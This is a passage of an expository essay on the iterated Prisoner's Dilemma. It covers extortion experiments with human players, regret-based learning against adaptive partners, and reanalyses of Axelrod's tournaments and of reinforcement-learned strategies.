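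Shulman also reports a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran with about twenty rules. An extortioner with a factor of 2 came second in matches won and second to last in points. The unconditional defector won the most matches and scored the fewest points.

Extortion does better between two separate populations, where extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the symbionts that live in them, and let the symbionts adapt faster. The symbionts gained at first, but in the long run the hosts evolved to extort them, because the symbionts, which adapted faster, were the ones that adjusted. In one simulation the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus.

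This suggests that a player can defend itself by refusing to adjust. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, look for fixed rules that make extortion unprofitable for the extortioner, and call them "unbending". Generous zero-determinant rules are among them. For example, a partner can use a rule that keeps its shortfall from 3 points a round at twice the other player's. If the extortioner's factor is 3, the extortioner then gets 2.2 points a round and the partner gets 1.4. With a factor of 2, they get 2.33 and 1.67. With a factor of 1, both get 3. An extortioner who cares about its own points should therefore stop extorting, though the partner gets less than the extortioner until it does.

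Each player wants to keep its own strategy while the other adapts. A player who meets a stranger doesn't know which of them will adapt, and if neither does, both lose.

### Extorting people

People could be good targets for extortion because they learn, but they also resent unfair treatment. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them it was a program. Half of the programs used extortionate zero-determinant rules and half used generous ones. The stronger extortioner used an extortion factor of 3.

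The extortioners outscored their human partners, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the generous programs. The two extortionate programs averaged 19.2 and 20.8 euro cents a round, and the two generous ones 23.5 and 23.7. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with an extortioner and 68% with a generous program. In the last ten rounds, a third of the extortioners' partners refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of the generous programs' partners. Someone who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the stronger extortioner earned about 1.1 cents less a round, while the extortioner earned 2.9 cents less.

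These people may have been punishing the extortioner, or they may not yet have worked out what would earn them the most. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). They had 256 students play either 60 or 500 rounds, and told some of them that the partner was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when people played 500 rounds and knew that they faced a computer. In that condition the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. An earlier report on the same condition, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), gives the human average against the extortioner as 1.70. People facing the extortioner cooperated in 56% of the first hundred rounds and 76% of the last hundred.

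People who played 500 rounds but weren't told that their partner was a machine still cooperated more with the generous program than with the extortionate one, and the generous program earned more. This fits the idea that people refuse to cooperate in order to influence or punish somebody, and see less point in doing so to a computer. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which people played extortionate and generous programs, and also casts doubt on the assumption that people adapt only to raise their own scores.

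Even in its best result, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round over the whole match, slightly less than the 3 points from steady mutual cooperation. It averaged 3.13 over the last 60 rounds, but few players can expect to play hundreds of rounds with a partner who believes the player's rule will never change.

People who try extortion have mixed success. In the experiment reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners, but they earned less than generous players unless they received a €10 bonus for coming out ahead. They did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated.

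D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a related game in which only one of the two players could extort and partners changed every round. When partners could see how often the potential extortioner had cooperated in the past, 10 of 29 potential extortioners earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. When partners could see only the last move, none of 27 did. Partners who see the whole record can insist on, say, cooperation in three rounds out of four and punish anything less, but those who see only a single defection can't tell whether it belongs to such a pattern or to a less cooperative one.

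Power over the partner also helps. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports on players who could replace their partners. Those who extorted earned 27.1 cents on average and their partners earned 16.1, while those who didn't extort earned 22.1. Axelrod's version of the game rules out this kind of power.

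## Can a player learn whom it faces without setting off retaliation?

Whether a test defection is worthwhile depends on how common unconditional cooperators and grim players are, which a player facing a stranger may not know. The player could try to learn the partner's rule during the game. Machine learning researchers judge such attempts by *regret*, the amount by which a player's earnings fall short of what some simple alternative would have earned. Ideally, a learning rule's regret per round would shrink to zero as the game goes on, whoever the partner is.

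### Two kinds of regret

The usual measure is *external regret*, which is how much more the player would have earned by repeating the best single move against the moves the partner actually made. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that move is always defection. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout earn 3 a round, but constant defection would have earned 5 against the same cooperative moves, so each has an external regret of 2 a round. A player who always defects has none, even though it earns only about 1 a round against tit-for-tat. A learning rule that drives external regret to zero therefore ends up defecting in almost every round, as de Farias and Megiddo (2003) pointed out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*.

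The comparison goes wrong because the partner would not have kept cooperating with a defector. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, add that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. For example, once a player has provoked a grim partner into always defecting, cooperating would earn 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting then looks like the right choice, and external regret does not count the 3 a round that the player gave up. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts.

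*Adaptive regret* takes the partner's responses into account. Given a list of fixed strategies, it is

(the best average that any strategy on the list would have earned against this partner) − (the player's own average against this partner).

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) use this definition for endless games in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. Arora and colleagues had earlier proposed a version for a fixed number of rounds, called policy regret. The table compares the two measures in a very long game, with constant cooperation and constant defection as the only strategies on the list.

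| Partner | Player | Average payoff | External regret | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Always defects | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | Always defects | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The measures agree when the partner's moves don't depend on the player's, and give opposite verdicts when the partner is a conditional cooperator.

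### The first defection

Adaptive regret is the right thing to minimise, but no player can bring it to zero against every partner. The two partners that rule out a best strategy, the unconditional cooperator and the grim player, also show this. In a very long game, a player that never defects falls short of the best possible payoff by 2 a round against the unconditional cooperator, and one that defects even once falls short by at least 2 a round against the grim player.

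The two partners behave identically until the player first defects, so the player has the same probability x of ever defecting against either one. The player's expected loss is at least 2(1 − x) a round against the unconditional cooperator and at least 2x against the grim player. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at x = 1/2, so the player gets the best guarantee by tossing a fair coin to decide whether ever to defect, which still leaves an expected loss of 1 a round.

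With other payoffs, the best probability of defecting is (T − R)/(T − P), and the remaining loss is (T − R)(R − P)/(T − P). If T were 4 instead of 5, the player should defect with probability 1/3 and would lose 2/3 of a point a round. The loss is above zero in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

Arora and colleagues prove a more general version. Any learning rule makes some opening move with positive probability, and some opponent will punish exactly that move forever. If the player opens with that move, nothing it does from the second round on affects its payoff. Its external regret is therefore zero, although a different opening would have avoided the punishment.

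### Failure without a conflict of interest

One might blame all this on the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Loftin and Oliehoek show that the difficulty remains in fully cooperative games, where both players receive the same payoff. In their example, the learner chooses between two options and the partner chooses between the same two and a safe third:

| | Partner: option 1 | Partner: option 2 | Partner: safe option |
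|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner: option 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner: option 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays option 1 until the learner plays option 2, then plays safe for ever. Another follows the same rule with the two options swapped, so the learner's first move will set off one of them. By choosing at random, the learner averages 1.5 against each, half a point less than it could earn if it knew the partner's rule. Loftin and Oliehoek admit that grim triggers may seem unrealistic between players with a common goal, but think that someone might well retreat to a safe option after a partner behaves unexpectedly.

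They then ask whether learning becomes possible if every partner eventually forgives. The answer depends on how long forgiveness can take:

- A partner is *flexible* if every strategy on the learner's list shows its long-run value within a predictable time, whatever happened earlier. Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to constant cooperation and constant defection.
- A partner is *open-ended* if committing to a strategy for ever always earns the same long-run average, whatever happened earlier. There need be no limit on how long the learner must wait to see it.

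Every flexible partner is open-ended, but some plausible partners are open-ended without being flexible. Fictitious play, for instance, chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the other player's past moves. If the learner has played option 1 for 100 rounds, this partner will switch only after about 100 rounds of option 2, and after 1,000 rounds of option 1, the switch takes about 1,000. So no trial of fixed length will always reveal what option 2 is worth. Grim trigger is neither flexible nor open-ended.

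The main theorem is that no learning rule succeeds against all open-ended partners. The proof uses a game in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same one of N options and 0 otherwise. For any learning rule, Loftin and Oliehoek construct an open-ended partner against which its average falls short of the best fixed option's by at least an amount as close as one likes to

½ × ((N − 2)/N)².

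That is about 0.06 a round with three options and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows.

The construction depends on whether the learner ever stops exploring. If the learner eventually settles on one option, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly done so, then rewards only the option the learner was least likely to settle on. The learner usually ends up matching the partner one time in N, although another option would have matched it every time.

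If the learner never settles, the partner predicts how long the learner will stay with its current option and plays at random for that long. After that, the partner would match the option for as long as the learner kept to it, but the learner nearly always leaves too soon. If the learner leaves it to chance whether it ever settles, the partner uses whichever of these tactics does more damage, which gives the bound above.

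This partner must know the learner's rule in detail, and it also gives up its own points, because the payoffs are shared. Its strategy may be impossible to compute against a learner that may or may not settle. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learning rule could succeed against every computable open-ended partner.

They suggest considering only partners whose responses are rational given some belief about the learner, for instance partners who choose the simplest of their best replies. In the three-option game, this rules out a grim partner who is certain the learner will play option 1, since always playing option 1 is simpler and earns as much. The restriction rules out less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a partner thinks the learner is either grim or an unconditional defector, no rule earns more than grim trigger in the long run, and no simpler rule earns as much.

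### Partners who forget

De Farias and Megiddo avoid the obstacle by assuming that partners are flexible. Their Strategic Experts Algorithm picks a strategy from a list, follows it for a block of rounds, and records what it actually earned. Each time the algorithm returns to a strategy, the block is one round longer. In the i-th block, it picks a strategy at random with probability 1/i and otherwise picks the one with the best record, so it explores less often over time but never stops exploring.

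Cooperation looks worthwhile because the blocks grow. Suppose the list contains only constant cooperation and constant defection, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. A block of n defections that follows cooperation earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 1 + 4/n. A block of n cooperative moves that follows defection earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, an average of 3 − 3/n. In blocks of one round, defection appears to earn 5 and cooperation 0. Cooperation has the higher average only when the blocks last at least four rounds. As the blocks lengthen, the averages approach 1 for defection and 3 for cooperation, and the algorithm learns to cooperate.

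Against a grim partner, the same algorithm is certain to defect eventually, because it never stops exploring, and it earns at most 1 a round after that. De Farias and Megiddo also describe a coin-matching game in which the player can miss a reward rather than provoke a punishment. The opponent plays at random for a number of rounds and then lets the player win every later round, but only if the player's opening moves matched a secret sequence. If that sequence is ten random moves, the player has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it.

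Arora and colleagues assume that the opponent reacts only to the player's last m moves. They take any learning rule with low external regret, make it repeat each move for a whole block of rounds, and give it the block's average payoff as if from a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block can reflect moves made before it, so longer blocks measure the payoff from repeating a move more accurately. The learner doesn't need to know m. With a fixed number of moves to choose from, total policy regret grows no faster than the number of rounds to the power 2/3. Halving the guaranteed regret per round therefore takes about eight times as many rounds.

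*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the assumption to richer games, in which players meet in successive episodes. It assumes that the opponent responds only to the learner's last m policies, so once the learner has kept to one policy for m episodes, its earlier choices no longer matter.

Assuming that partners forget may be unsafe, since some designers have good reason to build partners that don't. In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) present two algorithms designed so that no player could gain by abandoning them. Each follows a standard learning method as long as the other player does the same, and switches permanently to punishment if the other player departs from it. A stranger who used a different learning method would therefore set off the punishment just by trying to learn.

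### Why grim trigger falls outside the newer guarantees

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding measure, *repeated policy regret*. It compares the player's score with what the best strategy in hindsight would have scored, given how the opponents would have responded to it. Both that strategy and the opponents' rules can change during the game. Two tit-for-tat players do almost perfectly by this measure. If the number of rounds is known, the best alternative for either is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points in total at the usual payoffs, however long the game is.

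Liu and colleagues prove that without limits on memory, no player can guarantee that its regret per round will shrink toward zero. The strategy used for comparison must change slowly and must not depend on the whole history of play. Otherwise the player could be measured against a strategy that happens to guess every coin toss correctly.

The opponent's memory must also be limited. The proof adds two extra moves to the Prisoner's Dilemma, available only to the opponent. In the first round, the opponent plays one of them, which determines whether it will copy the player's first move or do the opposite in the second round. It then repeats its second-round move forever. The player must choose its first move without knowing which rule the opponent will follow, and if it chooses wrong, the opponent defects forever.

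Limiting how many rounds an opponent can look back doesn't rule out permanent retaliation, because the opponent can store information in its own moves. A grim player, for example, needs to remember only one round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise, so its own defections keep the punishment going.

Liu and colleagues therefore require memories to fade. Take two histories that agree on the last L rounds. The opponent's probability of making any given move after one history, divided by its probability after the other, must lie between

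1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)),

where γ is some number below 1. As L grows, both limits approach 1, so events in the distant past must make almost no difference. Grim trigger breaks this condition because a single defection changes its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0, no matter how many identical rounds follow.

Read strictly, the condition also excludes tit-for-tat without noise. It has to hold even when two histories have no recent rounds in common (L = 0), so no move can be certain after one history and impossible after another. If 1% of moves go wrong, tit-for-tat meets the condition with γ = 0.99, because it cooperates with probability 0.99 or 0.01 depending only on the last round. A noisy grim player who remembers the first defection has the same two probabilities, but the difference persists however many rounds follow, so no γ below 1 is enough. The grim player with a one-round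 memory would meet the condition, but only because noise makes it forgiving. If both players cooperated by accident in the same round, cooperation would restart.

Partners with fading memories can still be hard to learn about. One of Liu and colleagues' methods minimises a simplified version of their measure, but its guarantee covers two-player games only if γ is at most 1/8. A partner's chance of cooperating then differs by at most 1/15 between any two histories. Such a partner barely responds to defection, so the best reply is to defect. Another method covers noisy tit-for-tat, provided the partner changes its rule slowly, but it needs about sixteen times as many rounds to halve the permitted regret per round.

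### Excusing early mistakes

One can also leave the partners unrestricted and choose a measure that doesn't count early mistakes against the player. Loftin and Oliehoek's *open-ended regret* compares the player's average payoff with what a fixed strategy could earn after the worst possible opening. With a grim-trigger partner, that opening includes a defection, after which no strategy can average more than 1, so a player who triggers the punishment and then defects for ever has no open-ended regret. The benchmark stays at 3 with tit-for-tat and 5 with the unconditional cooperator.

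By this measure, a player who defects once and then responds sensibly succeeds against all three partners. It ends up earning 5 a round from the unconditional cooperator, 3 from tit-for-tat and 1 from the grim player. But this success is partly a matter of definition, since a more cautious player would have kept earning 3 from the grim player. The main theorem's impossibility result also holds for this measure, because past mistakes never do lasting damage with an open-ended partner, so open-ended regret equals adaptive regret.

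### Starting from a prior

All these results concern players who must succeed against every partner of some kind. A player with a prior, a probability for each rule the partner might be using, can instead aim for the highest expected total. In a classic result, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that if players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies in use, players who update those beliefs eventually predict future play accurately. If they also choose best replies to their beliefs, they eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs are compatible whenever each player gives the other's true strategy some positive probability, which game theorists call a "grain of truth".

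One of Kalai and Lehrer's examples is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, each player thinks the other is playing grim trigger but will start defecting anyway on a private date, which may be never. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the dates, its best reply is another rule of this kind, so each player uses the kind of strategy the other expects. A player who strongly expects the partner to defect on a certain date will defect just before it. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the players either cooperate for ever or, from some round on, both defect for ever.

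These players learn to predict the moves that actually occur, but not necessarily how the partner would have responded to a defection that never happens. Suppose a player thinks the partner is an unconditional cooperator with probability u and a grim player otherwise. By the earlier calculation for a partner who may be grim, the player should defect at δ = 0.9 only if u is above 4/9, meaning that grim trigger is less than 56% likely.

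If u is 0.4, the player cooperates. Both kinds of partner then cooperate too, so u stays at 0.4 for ever. The player predicts every move correctly, but if the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the player forgoes 20 points and never finds out. This is why *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* warns that a player may never learn to act optimally even with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues say the main obstacle is that players believe exploring is too dangerous.

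For games whose rules the players don't know, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which explores more. The player draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. In the example, the player would pick the unconditional cooperator with probability 0.4 each time, and would be 92% likely to have defected by the end of the fifth stretch of play. It would eventually learn the partner's type, but a grim partner would never cooperate again. Thompson sampling guarantees only that play becomes nearly optimal given the history so far, so this guarantee, much like open-ended regret, doesn't count the loss of cooperation as a failure.

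It is also unclear where a suitable prior would come from. Loftin and Oliehoek point out a circularity: a player's prior has to allow for the partner's strategy, which depends on the partner's beliefs about the player, which depend on the player's prior. Nachbar turned this into an impossibility result in 1997. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues give, four conditions cannot all hold:

- The players learn to predict each other.
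- The set of rules they consider still contains a rule after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the moves.
- For every randomising rule in the set, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising rule gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

This version covers only games in which neither player has a dominant move, so it doesn't apply directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Foster and Young's *Impossibility of predicting* gives examples of very simple games with private information in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

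Wyeth and colleagues avoid Nachbar's result by giving up the third condition. Their set contains every computable strategy, along with best replies to beliefs about the set. But all the players need access to the same "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about how programs using it will behave. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

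These theorems prove that every learning rule fails against some partner. They don't show that such partners are common, which matters to a player with a reasonable prior. The partner in Loftin and Oliehoek's proof needs to know the learner's rule, which few strangers would. The difficulty of telling an unconditional cooperator from a grim player is more worrying, because both follow ordinary rules and neither needs to know anything about the learner.

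Even there, a correct prior limits the expected loss. At δ = 0.9, a player who cooperates scores on average 20u points less than someone who knew the partner's rule, and a player who defects scores 16(1 − u) points less. The player can choose the option with the smaller loss, so the expected loss is at most 8.9 points, which occurs at u = 4/9. If the player is 95% sure that the partner is grim (u = 0.05), the expected loss is 1 point.

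The greater danger is a wrong prior that the game never corrects. If a player believes that only 5% of partners cooperate unconditionally when nearly all of them do, it will cooperate in every match, lose 20 points in nearly all of them, and see nothing that contradicts its belief. To correct that belief, it would need evidence from outside its own games, such as records of how similar partners responded when other players defected.

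## How the best rule depends on the other programs

Computer tournaments provide this kind of evidence about programs, because every match shows how one rule responded to another's defections. They haven't settled which rule is best, though. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, but critics have long suspected that it won because of the programs it happened to meet.

### Changing the contest

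Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, kept the match scores from Axelrod's first tournament but chose the winner differently. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent the top scorer in each group to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42% of the 756,756 possible groupings, more often than any other program, but it won only 11% of the tournaments. Two other nice programs, labelled T&C and S&R, won 30% and 25%.

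Both of those programs defected on the last two moves of a match, which every entrant knew would last 200 moves. Suppose S&R meets tit-for-tat and another ordinary nice program in the final, and each program also plays its own copy. S&R scores 600 against each rival and 596 against its copy, or 1,796. Tit-for-tat scores 595 against S&R and 600 in each of its other two matches, or 1,795. It loses by one point, and only because entrants knew the length of the match in advance. Entrants to the second tournament didn't, so this result has little bearing on tit-for-tat's second victory.

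Tit-for-tat ranks last by matches won because it can never outscore a partner. In the first tournament, the ranking by matches won had almost no correlation with the ranking by points (−0.10), and in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs the correlation was negative (−0.45). A player who wants points for their own sake has no reason to care about matches won.

The payoffs could matter more. Rapoport and colleagues suggest trying T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, where being exploited once wipes out the earnings from 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat would then deter defection only if δ were at least 199/201, which means a game of about 100 rounds on average, instead of three with the usual payoffs. They suspect that tit-for-tat would lose such a tournament, but they didn't run one. However, in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mathieu and Delahaye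 (2017) changed the payoffs from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 2, 1, 0 and 0 in a contest of 66 rules, and the ranking hardly changed. This is a mild test, and the new game isn't quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, because P equals S.

### Running the second tournament again

The program that ran Axelrod's second tournament is lost, but Fortran code for all 63 entries survives on a University of Michigan website. Knight and colleagues made small changes so that modern compilers would accept it, then wrote an interface that calls the original functions, so they didn't have to guess at any entry's behaviour from a written description. Axelrod reported five matches per pair but listed only four lengths, so they calculated the fifth, 156 moves, from his reported average of 151.

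Tit-for-tat won 63.2% of the 25,000 runs, but its lead was narrow. It averaged 2.878 points a round, against 2.861 for Otto Borufsen's program, which won 31.4%. Axelrod ran the tournament once, and with different random numbers another program would have won more than one time in three. The rest of the ranking held up well. Forty programs changed places, but most moved only one to three positions.

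The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. It cooperates for ten moves and plays tit-for-tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the partner has just defected and the partner's cooperation rate is below both 60% and a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because of a bug, the surviving code never resets its count of the partner's cooperative moves. Moves counted in earlier matches would make a partner look more cooperative than it was, so the program would punish too rarely.

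Knight and colleagues corrected the bug, and there was only one run in which the corrected program outscored the programs now ranked second and third. It is unclear whether the bug affected the 1980 result. The bug would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each match separately.

### Borufsen's program

Borufsen's program came third in 1980 and attracted little attention. According to Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, it plays tit-for-tat with three additions:

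- After three rounds of mutual defection in a row, it cooperates once.
- If the players have swapped moves three times in a row, each defecting in turn, it replaces its next defection with cooperation.
- At its check every 25 moves, it switches to defection until the next check if the partner has cooperated fewer than three times since the last one. It does the same if the partner cooperated 8 to 17 times and fewer than 70% of those moves followed its own cooperation, because such a partner is probably choosing at random.

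If a tit-for-tat partner defects once by accident, the two programs start alternating defections, and Borufsen's program ends this after four further defections. After a run of mutual defection with a tit-for-tat partner, the first addition makes Borufsen's program cooperate once. That move only turns the mutual defection into alternation, which the second addition then ends.

These repairs were rarely needed in Axelrod's tournament. The programs cooperated in 75% of moves, and the best ones cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Many entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first victory and designed their programs to cooperate with it.

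### Newcomers and noise

Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 rules from the Axelrod-Python library that had not competed in 1980 and added every combination of one to four of them to the original 63.

| Newcomers | Possible fields | Tit-for-tat first | Borufsen's program first | A newcomer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
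| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 63.2% above, because each field's winner here is based on 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck. In the last column, none of the newcomers could win alone against the old field, even though they included rules that researchers had trained specifically to win tournaments.

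Knight takes this as a sign of how well the field suited tit-for-tat, rather than as proof of the rule's strength. In a post about the work, Knight and colleagues write, "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." The larger tournaments support this reading. When Knight and colleagues added the rules from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, a generous zero-determinant rule won, Borufsen's program came second and tit-for-tat fourth. When they added all 209 library rules at once, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries but came only 16th.

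Noise changed the ranking even without new programs. With a 1% chance that a move would come out wrong, cooperation among the 63 programs fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. The winner cooperated in 61% of moves and tit-for-tat in 70%. Tit-for-tat had held up under the same error rate when Axelrod reran his first tournament, but that result didn't carry over to the programs in the second. The comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have made their programs more forgiving if they had expected mistakes.

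### Starting from other populations

The same objection applies to Axelrod's simulated generations. *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Binmore's review of Axelrod's later book of the same name, describes how Bruce Linster repeated the simulation with an endless game. Tit-for-tat again became the most common rule, but it made up only slightly more than a sixth of the population. It had led in five of Axelrod's six variations, but when Linster explored the possible starting mixtures systematically, it led in only about a quarter of them.

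Linster also tried a population of all the rules that need at most two internal states. From a wide variety of starting points, grim trigger ended up with more than half the population. Zagorsky and colleagues used the same rules, but their players made mistakes and moved in turn, and Forgiver usually did best. Grim trigger's success in Linster's version therefore seems to depend on players not making mistakes.

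Binmore also reports simulations by Daniel Probst in which new rules kept appearing. Tit-for-tat and similar rules did well early on, but rules that open with a defection later took over. The simplest of these, tat-for-tit, defects until its partner defects, then cooperates until the partner defects again. Two copies both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. If the partner always cooperates, tat-for-tit defects every round and earns 5 points each time. Against tit-for-tat, however, its payoffs cycle through 5, 1 and 0, an average of 2 per round. Its success depends on meeting enough copies of itself and enough partners it can exploit.

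To avoid hand-picking opponents, Mathieu and Delahaye entered every deterministic rule with a given memory, such as all 1,024 rules that depend on the player's last move and the partner's last two. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds without noise, and successful rules multiplied from one generation to the next. The best rules were mostly hybrids of tit-for-tat and grim trigger. One of them plays tit-for-tat until the partner defects twice in a row and then defects forever. When they added it to the 1,024 rules, it finished first and tit-for-tat finished 13th. In their overall ranking, grim trigger came just above tit-for-tat. They conclude that tit-for-tat is not severe enough and grim trigger is slightly too severe.

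Entering every possible rule keeps the researcher's preferences out of the selection, but it introduces a different bias because many of the starting partners ignore what the player does. Among the 32 rules that depend on each player's last move, four behave exactly like an unconditional cooperator and four like an unconditional defector, while only one behaves like tit-for-tat and one like grim trigger.

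Among the 1,024 rules that depend on the player's last two moves and the partner's last one, the winner defected first, then cooperated, and then played almost exactly like tit-for-tat. It placed only 16th in a mixed field of 66 rules. Its opening makes it and tit-for-tat take turns defecting indefinitely, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

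### Rules trained to win

If the best rule depends on the other programs, researchers can search for it by training rules against those programs. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes such a search using the Axelrod-Python library. The most successful rule it found is a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two and the player's own last two. An evolutionary algorithm started with 40 candidate tables and scored each by its average payoff against the library. It kept the best ten, made altered and recombined copies of them, and repeated the process for up to 500 generations. The team also trained small neural networks and rules with a fixed number of internal states.

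They then ran a tournament of 176 rules 50,000 times, with matches of 200 rounds. Trained rules took the top eleven places, and the lookup table led with 2.955 points a round. Tit-for-tat never won. A two-strikes grim trigger came 14th with 2.844.

The leaders never defected first. This is evidence about test defections because training rewarded only a rule's own points, so a rule could have opened with a defection if that raised its score. Harper and colleagues think the leaders may never defect first because several opponents in the library retaliate harshly.

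The trained rules took advantage of weaker programs, but only after those programs had defected. The one that came tenth remembers only the previous round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and it cooperates 52% of the time after it cooperated and its partner defected. It never cooperates after it defected and its partner cooperated. If a partner defects once and then always cooperates, this rule has a 48% chance of defecting in the next round, and if it does, it keeps defecting for the rest of the match.

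Harper and colleagues report that the Desired Belief Strategy, a rule designed by people, won about three-quarters of the tournaments with 5% noise but didn't win with 1% noise. It keeps a model of its partner and tries to tell accidents from changes of behaviour. They also admit that the best settings for a trained rule depend on the pool of opponents. Since they trained and tested their rules on largely the same library, the tournament shows what a player can gain by knowing the pool of opponents, but it is weaker evidence of how the rules would do against unfamiliar partners.

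A rule can also do well in a tournament for reasons that wouldn't help it spread through a population. In a field of 176 different rules, a program hardly ever meets a copy of itself, so it loses little by playing badly with one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained a rule with two rounds of memory. It forgives a defection in the first round, cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection, and otherwise copies the partner. In a field of eight rules, it came second to gradual tit-for-tat. In a population where successful rules spread, it eventually displaced gradual tit-for-tat, because its copies recovered faster from early defections and so earned more from each other. Borufsen's program ends mutual defection in much the same way, but waits for three rounds.

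### What the winners had in common

Results from a single set of programs can't settle which rule is best, so *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) used about 45,600 tournaments, each with 3 to 195 rules drawn at random from the library. A quarter of the tournaments were standard, a quarter had noise, a quarter had an uncertain end, and a quarter had both noise and an uncertain end. The main analysis includes noisy tournaments only if their error rate was at most 10%.

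No rule was best in all four types of tournament. A trained rule ranked first in standard tournaments and the Desired Belief Strategy ranked first in noisy ones. Tit-for-tat was not in the top 15 in any type. Grim trigger came tenth in tournaments with an uncertain end, and the hybrid that Mathieu and Delahaye favoured made the top eight in every type except the standard one. The best rule overall was one with 16 internal states that Harper and colleagues had trained with 5% noise. It finished in the top four in every type.

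Glynatsi and colleagues then looked for features associated with a high finish and used them to revise Axelrod's advice. They kept his advice to be nice but qualified it, because more cooperative rules tended to finish higher in standard tournaments but lower in noisy ones, and some winners of short matches defected often.

Reciprocity remains useful too, but the right amount of forgiveness varies. In all four types of tournament, rules that cooperated straight after being exploited tended to finish lower. With other features held constant, this penalty was about a fifth as large in noisy tournaments as in standard ones. Rules that cooperated more often after mutual defection also tended to finish lower in all four types. This doesn't necessarily count against Borufsen's first repair, which acts only after three rounds of mutual defection, because the overall rate of cooperation after mutual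 defection doesn't distinguish an occasional attempt at repair from a habit of giving in.

Most of the later winners are complicated, so Axelrod's warning against being too clever was wrong. Training produced rules that people had not managed to design.

Glynatsi and colleagues revise Axelrod's advice against envy, recommending instead that players be "a little bit envious". They found that rules whose behaviour more closely resembled extortion tended to finish higher. Full extortioners still did badly, because they couldn't settle into cooperation with strong partners.

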